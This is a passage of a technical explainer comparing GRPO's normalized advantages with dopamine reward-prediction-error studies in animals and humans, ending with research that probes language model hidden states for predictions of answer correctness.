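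| | GRPO | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reward compared with | Average for several answers to the same prompt | Prediction learned from past experience |
| Time of the expectation | After all the answers have scores | Before the outcome |
| Scale of the difference | Standard deviation of the group | Range of rewards that a cue predicts, with further variation between neurons |

### What the division does in GRPO

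In the example with two correct answers out of eight, rewards of 1 and 0 gave advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 instead. The mean rises from 0.25 to 2.5 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 4.33, so the advantages are

correct: (10 − 2.5)/4.33 = +1.73

wrong: (0 − 2.5)/4.33 = −0.58

GRPO divides each answer's error by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so multiplying all those rewards by ten leaves the scaled errors unchanged. A developer therefore could not make training put more weight on medical questions by making correct answers to them worth ten times as much.

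The relative sizes of rewards within a group still matter, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Suppose an answer earns 1 for being correct and 0.1 for having the right format. If all eight answers are correct and four have the right format, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if all eight had the right format but only four were correct. Wei and colleagues mostly left out the division in their control tasks because the standard deviations of continuous rewards can differ between groups by orders of magnitude.

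With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, a correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to the earlier formula, √((1 − p)/p). At a success rate of 5%, a correct answer gets +4.36 and a wrong one −0.23. At 95%, a correct answer gets +0.23 and a wrong one −4.36.

These large numbers apply to only a few answers, so they exaggerate the effect on the whole update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for one group. The update is proportional to the average gradient of log π for the correct answers minus the average for the wrong ones. GRPO multiplies this difference by the group's standard deviation, σ, and Dr. GRPO by σ².

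| Correct answers out of eight | Weight in GRPO (σ) | Weight in Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An evenly split group has the largest weight under both methods. A group with one correct answer has 66% of that weight under GRPO but 44% under Dr. GRPO, so dividing by the group's standard deviation shifts training towards very hard and very easy questions. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. They point out that reinforcement learning methods usually divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which keeps the relative weights of questions the same. Dr. GRPO drops the division so that raising the success rate by one percentage point counts equally on every question.

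Neither method learns from a group whose answers all score alike, and with right-or-wrong rewards the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group gives GRPO no signal when its answers are all right or all wrong. For groups of eight, the chance of this is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 66% at a rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick calculated this chance for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would give no signal. DAPO discards these groups and samples others in their place.

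The missing signal offsets part of the difficulty bias. In the limit of very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. This gap may overstate the benefit of dividing by σ, because σ is never above 1/2, which makes GRPO's steps at least twice as large unless the learning rates compensate. The simulation also used a separate one-weight policy for each problem instead of a language model, so progress on one problem could not interfere with another.

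### Dopamine responses that adapt to the range of rewards

Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, tested whether dopamine neurons' response to a reward depends on what else the animal might have received. They recorded from individual neurons in two macaques that had learned what several pictures predicted. For one monkey, each of three pictures meant a 50% chance of liquid two seconds later. The volume was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml, depending on the picture.

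If the monkey expected the average, the prediction errors on rewarded trials were 0.025, 0.075 and 0.25 ml, a tenfold range. Yet the 57 neurons responded almost identically to all three rewards. GRPO's formula also gives all three the same scaled error, +1, because it divides each error by the gamble's standard deviation, which is half the reward's volume.

Dopamine neurons responded more to larger volumes when no picture came first, so they were not simply at their limit. In the second monkey, the same 0.15 ml raised the average activity of 53 neurons when the alternative was 0.05 ml and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5 ml. The researchers used too few gambles to establish exactly what sets the scale, but they found limited evidence that it was the gap between the possible volumes rather than their average.

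People's brains show a similar pattern. In *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016) scanned 27 people as they predicted a series of rewards in pounds. The rewards came from distributions with averages of £35 or £65 and standard deviations of £5, £10 or £15. A symbol showed whether the variation was small, medium or large, but participants had to learn the averages.

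Scaling makes sense in this task because a miss of £10 is two standard deviations in the narrowest distribution, so the prediction probably needs to change, but is ordinary noise in the widest one. Activity in the midbrain and ventral striatum rose more steeply with the size of the error when the standard deviation was small. In the midbrain, this adaptation was stronger in later trials than in early ones. Participants with stronger adaptation in either region made more accurate predictions, with rank correlations of about 0.4.

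The participants' behaviour showed only partial scaling. In the best-fitting model, the divisor grew more slowly than the logarithm of the standard deviation. That logarithm increases only 1.7-fold between £5 and £15, whereas GRPO's divisor would triple. Fitting a model to behaviour also can't distinguish a scaled error from a changed learning rate, an ambiguity Coddington and colleagues also faced when studying licking in mice. The scans were more consistent with scaled errors, though functional MRI does not isolate dopamine neurons. Participants also knew that their payment on some trials depended on the standard deviation, which may have encouraged them to scale their errors. A later placebo-controlled drug study, *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (2017), links the scaling more directly to dopamine.

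### Neurons with different expectations

Both experiments treat dopamine as one signal based on one expectation of reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) proposed that different dopamine neurons use different expectations, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Together, these expectations would describe the whole range of likely rewards instead of only the average.

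Such a range develops if neurons weight good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a value V changes at a rate α⁺ after positive errors and α⁻ after negative ones. V stops drifting when the two effects balance:

½ α⁺ (10 − V) = ½ α⁻ V, so V = 10 α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

If positive and negative errors count equally, V is the average, 5. If positive errors count three times as much, V is 7.5, and if negative errors do, it is 2.5. Statisticians call these values expectiles. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that learning with unequal weights on positive and negative errors converges to them for a general class of random rewards.

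Dabney and colleagues tested the proposal by reanalysing earlier recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received water in one of seven amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The neurons differed in their reversal points, the amount at which a neuron's response changes from a dip to a burst. Five microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 of the 40 neurons and lowered that of 10, whereas a single shared expectation would give them all about the same reversal point. Neurons that weighted positive errors more heavily tended to have higher reversal points, as the theory predicts. In the other task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% odour and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones, when chance would produce about 3 in total.

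The researchers also approximately reconstructed the distribution of rewards from the neurons' reversal points and asymmetries. The samples were small, but the differences between neurons appeared within single animals and in both halves of the data, so random noise is unlikely to explain them.

Later studies found related patterns elsewhere. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex varied in their value predictions, and that these predictions correlated with how the neurons weighted positive and negative errors. The neurons also differed in how fast they learned from each kind of error. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* identified a circuit in the mouse striatum that tracks the variance of reward, according to the news summary *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning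 Beyond Just Mean Rewards* (2025).

Some of the variation may depend on where the neurons send their signals. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* fitted a learning model to neurons with different targets in the striatum. In the model, neurons projecting to the accumbens core gave accurate values, while those projecting to the dorsolateral striatum consistently underestimated reward. This could reflect different functions in the two regions as well as a shared code for the distribution.

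GRPO has no counterpart to this population of expectations, since it computes only one mean and one standard deviation for each group.

### Expectations before and after the outcome

The monkeys' expectation depended on earlier trials with the same picture and was in place two seconds before the liquid was due. GRPO instead computes both its average and its scale from the outcomes it is scoring, which requires parallel attempts from the same state. An animal cannot make parallel attempts, because by its second try it has already drunk the first reward and its synapses may have changed.

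With a learned expectation, identical outcomes can also produce nonzero errors. If a model has a 25% chance of solving a prompt, all eight answers will fail about 10% of the time. An accurate critic would give each failure an error of −0.25, but GRPO gives each one an advantage of 0.

The group size also limits how large an advantage a success can get. One correct answer out of eight always gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, whether the model's true success rate is one in eight or one in a thousand. Using the true success rate and standard deviation instead would give the one-in-a-thousand success an advantage of about +31.6.

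### Whether rescaling leaves one fixed sum to maximize

In the standard theory, training favours whatever produces the largest total reward. This may not hold if the scale of the errors depends on the context.

For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, the departure is mild. On any single prompt, the average update still points towards a higher success rate. Across prompts, the division changes the exchange rate. Bay and Yearick, crediting Thrampoulidis and colleagues, explain that with very large groups GRPO increases the average of

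2 arcsin √p

instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%. Suppose a change to the model would raise one prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% and lower another's from 50% to 48.5%. The expected number of correct answers would fall, so Dr. GRPO would oppose the change. GRPO would favour it, because the transformed score gains 0.044 on the first prompt and loses 0.030 on the second.

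This is still a fixed sum, but it adds up transformed success rates instead of rewards. A model that could solve every prompt would maximize both sums, so the difference matters mainly when improving on some prompts limits success on others.

GRPO departs further from maximizing average reward when rewards are graded and groups are small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers in a group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose one strategy always earns 1, and another earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second earns twice as much on average, but the first earns more in 80% of comparisons between them, so GRPO trains the model towards the first.

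Sometimes no fixed score for each strategy could explain the direction of training. For example, three strategies might each earn one of three equally likely rewards: 2, 4 or 9 for A; 1, 6 or 8 for B; and 3, 5 or 7 for C. All three average 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine comparisons. Larger groups weaken this effect because a single answer then has little influence on the divisor.

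For dopamine, the timing of the expectation makes a difference. If a cue sets the scale c before the outcome, a value trained on the errors (r − V)/c stops drifting when

E[(r − V)/c] = 0, so V = E[r]

The scale affects the speed of learning, but V still settles at the true average. For the same reason, a divisor that doesn't depend on the action or its outcome leaves the best action in each situation unchanged. Tobler and colleagues' results fit this account. The neurons' responses to the pictures and the monkeys' licking before the reward both increased with the expected volume, so information about size was available earlier in the trial even though it was missing from the responses to the liquid.

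Scaling positive and negative errors differently changes where values settle. Offered a certain reward of 6 or an even gamble between 0 and 10, an animal guided by the optimistic value of 7.5 would gamble, and one guided by the pessimistic value of 2.5 would not. The effect on behaviour depends on how the brain combines its many values, which Dabney and colleagues leave open. In their recordings, the share of the total weight given to positive errors, α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻), averaged 0.48. A simple average of those neurons' values would put the gamble at 4.8, close to its true average of 5.

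Dopamine responses also reflect subjective value. An animal's utility function is the curve relating amounts of reward to their subjective worth, and *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes larger responses to the same error where this curve is steeper. If the curve is fixed, the animal could still maximize its total utility, even if it did not maximize the volume of juice. But a fixed curve can't explain the nearly equal responses to 0.05 and 0.5 ml, since dopamine neurons distinguished these volumes when they came without a cue.

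## What value signals do while an animal acts

Scaling an error changes how much an animal learns from an outcome. Dopamine also seems to affect what the animal is doing at the time. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, makes many kinds of behavior more vigorous, and some effects of high drug doses appear too quickly to plausibly result from learning. According to the review *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, rodents with impaired dopamine transmission can still tell better rewards from worse ones, but they often eat freely available chow instead of pressing a lever for the food they prefer. In *What does dopamine mean?*, Berke (2018) calls it a problem that the same chemical influences both learning and motivation.

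### The cost of being slow

Most reinforcement learning models of dopamine cover which action an animal chooses, but not how fast it acts. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, added speed to the choice. Their simulated rat picks an action, such as pressing a lever, and the time τ to spend on it. Acting quickly takes more effort, which costs c/τ. Acting slowly uses time in which the rat could have been earning rewards. If the rat earns R̄ per second on average, this opportunity cost is R̄τ. When speed has no other consequences, the best τ minimizes

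c/τ + R̄τ

Setting the derivative to zero gives τ = √(c/R̄). If c is 4, a rat that earns 1 unit of reward per second should take 2 seconds over the action, and a rat that earns 4 should take 1 second.

The opportunity cost applies to everything the rat does, including actions that earn nothing. This could explain why hungry rats work faster even when pressing a lever for water. Hunger makes food more valuable, which raises the average reward rate R̄, so the rat should finish drinking or grooming sooner and get back to earning food.

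Niv and colleagues suggested that tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level of dopamine, represents the average reward rate R̄ in the nucleus accumbens. If so, a drug that raises this level would speed up behavior without any learning. Williams also suggested a running average of reward as one possible baseline for REINFORCE. As a baseline, the average affects only the update after an action, but in Niv and colleagues' theory it sets the speed of the action itself. A brain could use the same estimate for both purposes by sending it to two places.

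The effect of dopamine is more certain than the theory's explanation for it. The theory does not predict the result stated in the title of *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), a study of healthy people.

People also move faster when they expect a reward. In Korbisch and Ahmed's *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (2026), participants reached for targets that gave a reward 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the time, then moved the hand back. They reached faster when a reward was more likely. The speed of the return depended on how surprising the outcome was, starting 212 milliseconds after the feedback. The peak return speed differed between the worst and best surprises by about 4% of the peak outward speed. The return could not change the outcome, so the effect does not look like a deliberate strategy. But the researchers did not measure dopamine,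 and another brain signal could be responsible.

### Starting work and learning from the result

Experiments on rats give more direct evidence. In *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) used a task from their laboratory's 2016 experiment. When a central port lit up, a rat could put its nose in and wait for a burst of noise. It then chose a port on the left or right. Each side had its own chance of producing a sugar pellet, and these chances changed without warning. Rats started a trial sooner when more of their recent trials had been rewarded.

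In the 2016 experiment, the team first measured dopamine in the accumbens once a minute. Dopamine rose and fell with the rate of reward, which explained about 15% of its variation. Faster measurements in six rats showed that the level changed within seconds and rose as each trial progressed. In every rat, the level matched the state values of a learning model more closely than it matched the model's prediction errors.

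The team then used light to stimulate dopamine neurons for half a second, on a random 30% of trials. The stimulation released about as much dopamine as an unexpected reward. Its effect depended on when it came:

- When it came as the central port lit up, rats that were not already waiting there started sooner. The median delay fell from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. The stimulation did not make them more likely to repeat that trial's choice on the next one.
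- When it came as the rat reached a side port, the rat was more likely to choose that side again on the next trial. It did not start the next trial any sooner.

The early stimulation made rats more likely to set off, but it did not make them run faster. Suppressing dopamine neurons at that moment made them less likely to set off. Rats already waiting at the port responded slightly more slowly. The measured delays come from only four rats, but the experiment is good evidence that dopamine can affect a decision immediately, as well as through learning.

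One signal could serve both purposes if its level indicated value and its sudden changes indicated errors. Mohebi and colleagues tested whether the level came from the firing of dopamine neurons. They identified 27 of these neurons in the part of the ventral tegmental area that supplies dopamine to the accumbens core, and compared their firing with dopamine release there.

| | Firing of dopamine neurons | Dopamine release in the accumbens core |
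|---|---|---|
| Periods with more frequent reward | No significant change | Higher |
| Cue that signals a reward | Brief burst, larger if rewards have been rare | Brief rise, larger if rewards have been rare |
| Rat approaches the central port after a long delay | No matching increase | Rises before arrival |

The researchers concluded that bursts of dopamine neuron firing support learning, while local control of dopamine release in the accumbens supports motivation. Release can change without a change in firing because other neurons act directly on the ends of dopamine fibres. Release followed reward rate in the accumbens core but not in the surrounding shell or the dorsomedial striatum.

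Twenty-seven neurons are a small sample, and the team could not rule out that it had missed a group of cells. Its argument also relied on the claim that no study had found value-related firing in dopamine neurons. *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis* (de Jong, Liang and Lammel, 2025) cites earlier evidence that a steady rise in dopamine, one candidate for such a signal, also occurs in the cell bodies.

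### Why dopamine rises on the way to a reward

As an animal approaches an expected reward, dopamine in the ventral striatum often rises for several seconds, a pattern neuroscientists call a ramp. Ramps are hard to explain under the TD account, because a well-trained critic should make no prediction errors on a familiar route.

Suppose a rat walks down a corridor towards a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9 per step. The value is 0.59 with five steps to go, 0.73 with three and 0.9 with one. When the rat moves from three steps away to two, the TD error, γV(s′) − V(s), is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, as it is on every earlier step. So a correct value estimate rises as the rat approaches the reward, while the TD error stays at 0.

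The simplest reading is that the ramp is a value signal. This would be useful because a rat close to the food would have a stronger reason to keep going than one that had just set out. Mohebi and colleagues support this reading with recordings in which the ramps grew over a short run of rewards, while the error-like responses to cues shrank. They also argue that a signal used only for learning could not explain dopamine's well-established effects on motivation.

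An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that dopamine signals errors rather than value. Mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and the experimenters sometimes shifted them forward without warning. Dopamine jumped briefly after these shifts, and it jumped more when the shift was longer. An error signal should jump briefly in this way, whereas a value signal should rise to the level for the new position and stay there. Kim and colleagues argued that ordinary TD errors can ramp if the estimated value curves upwards steeply enough near the reward. But these errors should also train the value estimates, which would eliminate the errors.

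*Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, a 2026 paper, proposes a reason why the errors last. In its model, the brain has two sources of value. One is a table of stored values, V_TD, which TD errors slowly adjust. The other is a world model, a learned map of how one situation leads to another, from which the brain can quickly infer a value, V_MB. The error is

δ = r + γ[k V_MB(s′) + (1 − k) V_TD(s′)] − V_TD(s)

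where k sets how much the inferred value counts. The inferred value helps to form the target but is absent from the prediction, because the error's purpose is to correct the stored value.

Suppose the rat in the corridor has learned where the reward is, but its stored values are still 0. If k is 1/2 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.17 with ten steps to go, 0.30 with five and 0.41 with two. The error ramps up because the gap between the inferred and stored values grows as the rat nears the reward. As the stored values rise toward the inferred ones, the ramp flattens. In simulations, this arrangement trained the stored values faster than ordinary TD learning, but learning was slower than ordinary TD learning when the prediction also used the inferred value.

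The model fits two findings that are hard to explain with stored values alone. Guru and colleagues found that ramps in mice faded over long training on a track, then returned when the large and small rewards switched places. Krausz and colleagues found that the outcome at a goal changed the size of the ramp on the next visit, even if the rat took a different route. A world model can apply new information about the goal to every route at once.

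The public reviews that the journal eLife published with the paper point out that ordinary TD learning can already explain the results from the virtual corridor, and that the evidence on fading is mixed because Kim and colleagues saw ramps develop over days of training. One reviewer also noted a conflict with the circuit that Campbell and colleagues found, in which the same neurons supply both V(s′) and V(s). A separate input that affected only the target could push the stored values too high. The paper also does not address the difference between firing and release. Its clearest untested prediction is that silencing the path from the frontal cortex to dopamine neurons should abolish ramps.

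Even if the model is right, value still guides action as well as learning. The animal can act on inferred values, so it behaves well even when its stored values are not yet accurate. In this model, the value signal used during action comes from the world model rather than from dopamine.

### The case that dopamine mainly teaches

In *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, Long and Masmanidis (2025) argue that dopamine's main function is learning and that its fast effects on movement are small. Much of their case concerns the strength of artificial stimulation. In an experiment by Coddington and Dudman, stimulating dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra made mice move only when the signal was about five times as large as the response to a natural reward. Stimulation that matched the natural response still made mice prefer the place where they received it. Long, Masmanidis and their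 colleagues found a similar threshold in the striatum, where neurons changed their firing quickly and strongly only when dopamine release exceeded three to four times the natural level.

Another experiment in the review, by Lee and colleagues, compared the two functions in the same mice. A cue predicted a reward, and the mice licked in anticipation. Suppressing dopamine neurons just after the reward greatly reduced this licking, as expected if mice use the dopamine signal to learn what the cue means. Suppressing them as the licking began had a modest effect in the substantia nigra and no significant effect in the ventral tegmental area. Silencing the motor cortex had a larger effect before the reward than after it.

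Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Acts as a Movement Support System, Not a Speed Controller* reports further evidence for this view. Nicolas Tritsch and colleagues turned dopamine neurons on or off as mice pressed a weighted lever, and this did not change how vigorously the mice moved. Levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, improved movement by raising the background level of dopamine without restoring the fast bursts. Tritsch compares dopamine to engine oil, which a car needs to run but does not set its speed.

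These results are stronger evidence against the idea that dopamine controls the speed of a movement already under way than against the idea that it affects whether an animal starts one. In the 2016 port experiment, stimulation of about natural size made rats set off sooner but not run faster. Long and Masmanidis acknowledge that suppressing dopamine neurons has changed reward-seeking movements in several studies, often by making them less likely. Overstimulation cannot explain those results. Long and Masmanidis also accept that some groups of dopamine neurons may specialize in movement.

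Other recent work finds more overlap between the two functions. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) concludes from data analysis and modelling that prediction errors influence an animal's response to a cue directly as well as through learning. *A mechanism linking dopamine's roles in reinforcement, movement and motivation* describes brief dopamine signals that quickly change an animal's tendency to move and also have lasting effects, so their role is partly in performance and partly in learning.

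The dispute is about dopamine, and even if dopamine's role is limited, the critic's role remains an open question. In the TD account, dopamine carries the error, while other neurons, perhaps the D1 neurons of the accumbens, represent value. Those neurons could affect behavior through their own connections. Hennig and colleagues note that TD models usually assume that an animal's response to a cue reflects its estimate of value.

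A critic can also help an animal or network learn without taking part in performance. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained artificial networks on tasks that neuroscientists give to animals, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. A decision network chose the actions and learned by REINFORCE. A separate value network predicted the reward from the decision network's activity, and this prediction served as the baseline. Without the value network, learning sometimes succeeded but was much less reliable. After training, the decision network could do the tasks without the value network.

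That independence was built into the model, because the value network's output never reached the decision network. The model therefore shows that such an arrangement can work, but it doesn't show that brains use it. Song and colleagues point to experiments in which animals needed the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum) or the orbitofrontal cortex to learn or adapt, but not to carry out a skill they already had. When the model chose between different amounts of two goods, the value network's activity also resembled recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex.

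For well-practised responses, the brain's critic may thus resemble a baseline used only during training. This comparison is harder to extend to decisions about effort. According to Mohebi and colleagues, animals can respond to familiar cues without the accumbens core, but it is particularly important when they decide whether to work for a delayed reward.

### Expected success in a language model

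The separation that Song and colleagues built into their networks is standard in language models. Neither GRPO's group mean nor a separate PPO critic is normally used to generate an answer. If expected success affects what a model does as it writes, the estimate of success therefore has to come from the policy's own activity.

That is possible without a critic. Song and colleagues trained a value network to predict reward from the decision network's activity and choices, so this activity carried useful information about the chance of success. They also trained a version whose baseline was a simple linear readout of that activity. But information that another network can read may not affect the policy's choices.

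Training also gives a language model different reasons to use such an estimate. A rat that leaves a poor source of food gains time to find a better one, but a model that abandons a maths problem during training does not reach the next problem any sooner. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no penalty for length, giving up can never lead to more reward than continuing. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. A fixed limit on length instead gives the model a reason to drop a failing approach while there is still room to try another.

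Several behaviors could reveal a run-time estimate of success, though each has other possible causes.

| Behavior | Evidence for an estimate of success | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | The model stops when its real chances are low, even if the problem looks easy | Imitation of how people respond to problems that look hard |
| Working longer | It spends more tokens where further work is likely to help | Training that favours long answers in general |
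| Changing approach | It switches soon after its chances fall, before any error is visible in the text | A reaction to a contradiction it has already written |
| Asking for help or running a test | It does so more often when it is likely to be wrong | A fixed routine for certain kinds of task |

During a long task, the record of failed tests stays in the text, so a model could slow down or change course by reacting to those words, much as a rat's recent rewards affect how soon it starts work. Written self-checks are hard to interpret for the same reason.

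In a stronger test, researchers would find activity inside the model that predicts success and change it partway through an answer, much as dopamine neurons were stimulated when the port lit up. They would then see whether the model gives up sooner or works longer. Because the weights would be fixed, learning could not explain the result.

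## Predictions of success inside language models

Researchers look for estimates of success inside language models with probes, small models that they train to read a quantity from a network's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next). A successful probe shows that the information is present. To call the activity a critic, one would also want to know what it does. Three tests separate the possibilities:

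- Prediction: the activity rises and falls with the reward that the model can expect from its current state.
- Use: changing the activity changes what the model does next, as a higher or lower estimate of success should.
- Learning: the activity affects how the weights change after an outcome.

A separate PPO critic passes the tests of prediction and learning but fails the test of use, because the policy never receives its output. Activity inside the policy could pass the test of use but fail the test of learning.

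### What token probabilities reveal about value

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect value estimates in a policy. They start from an idealized learner that maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. A temperature, τ, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this learner is

π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/τ) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_c exp(Q*(s, c)/τ)

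Here Q*(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a and then acting optimally, with later bonuses included. The "soft" value of the state is V*(s) = τ log Z(s), so taking logarithms gives

log π*(a|s) = (Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/τ

The right-hand side is an advantage divided by the temperature, so a perfect policy of this kind contains exact information about how much better one token is than another.

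The token probabilities do not reveal the value of the state, V*. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the model is choosing between two tokens with Q* of 0.1 and 0.2. Their probabilities are 27% and 73%, and V* is about 0.23. If the two tokens have Q* of 0.8 and 0.9 instead, the probabilities are the same but V* is about 0.93. The probabilities therefore don't show whether the answer is likely to fail or succeed. V* is not simply the chance of success either, because it includes the bonus for randomness, which makes it higher than both Q* values in each case.

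Language models have one feature that makes the identity more informative. The chosen token fully determines the next state, s′, and the reward usually comes only at the end, so with no discounting Q*(s, a) equals V*(s′). Each token's log-probability is then a change in soft value:

τ log π*(a|s) = V*(s′) − V*(s)

Adding these up from the current token to the end of the answer gives r − V*(s), where r is the final reward. Someone who knew r could then work out the value, V*(s), but r is not available to a model halfway through an answer.

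Real models also fall short of the ideal because training stops before the policy is optimal and many GRPO runs include no bonus for randomness. Even an optimal policy need not represent V* anywhere, just as a rat can learn to turn right without storing how good each junction is. Xu and colleagues present the identity as motivation rather than proof, and experiments are needed to determine whether real models contain estimates of V*.

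### Predictions from the question alone

The simplest experiments look at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for trivia questions that it went on to answer correctly, and did the same for questions that it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

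w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along w. Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The table compares this direction with the confidence the model states when asked, and with a classifier whose only input is a numerical summary of the question from an unrelated model. The direction and the classifier were both trained only on trivia questions.

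| Test questions | Direction in the hidden states | Classifier that sees only the question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

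On trivia, the question-only classifier did better for five of the six models, so much of the prediction could come from recognizing hard questions. The direction transferred better than the classifier to most other subjects, which suggests that it also reflects what the particular model knows. It was nearly useless on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Directions trained on other datasets usually worked on their own kind of question but were often unrelated to each other, so these models seem to have several predictors of success instead of one general estimate.

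The examples with extreme scores suggest that the trivia direction may track how familiar the subject is. Among birth years that one model gave correctly, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored at the low end. A measure of familiarity would predict success at trivia without indicating whether a chain of reasoning was going well.

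Simple features of the question can also predict success. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 444 programming tasks and found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a first attempt would succeed. The paper therefore removed the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state before training one version of its probe, but other signs of difficulty could remain.

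Value depends partly on difficulty, since harder questions have a lower chance of success at the start. But a critic's estimate also has to change as the attempt proceeds. For the untrained rat, the value was 1/8 at the start of the maze and either 1/4 or 0 after one turn. A fixed difficulty score would have missed that change, so measurements taken while the model is answering are better evidence of such an estimate.

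### Predictions during the reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided long solutions into stretches that each ended in a provisional answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct. The probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. The probes' scores were also well calibrated in most tests, so about 80% of answers scored near 0.8 were correct.

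Some of the information was available before the provisional answer appeared. For one model, prediction accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower when the probe used only the first tenth of the paragraphs leading up to the answer, and 10 points lower when it used the first half.

A model trained on a problem may have memorized the answer, and a probe could detect that memorization instead of good reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues raise this objection to Zhang and colleagues' results in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), because one of the datasets was public before developers trained the models. They also point to the 10,000-token limit in part of Zhang and colleagues' study. When Nwadike and colleagues reran one of the models on recent AIME problems, 56.7% of its solutions exceeded that limit.

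The final result is also a coarse label for a partial solution, because every step of a failed attempt gets the same 0. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains some of its probes on a better target, a direct estimate of V(s). The researchers let the model continue from the same partial solution many times and record the share of continuations that end correctly.

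The most careful separation of difficulty from progress is in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Its model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for each token. On artificial logic questions, Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion. The exclusion matters because an earlier version of the test used all the text before the final-answer line, and 56% of those texts had already given the correct answer.

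The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did. Kirin also compared pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 84%, but it is probably above 50%. The question's difficulty can't explain this result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

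Even this signal may be available from the text alone, since a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. The comparison between answers to the same question was also inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model. Language models therefore pass the test of prediction, but the evidence that their estimates follow the progress of an answer is much weaker than the evidence that they reflect the question.

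### The proposed reward subsystem

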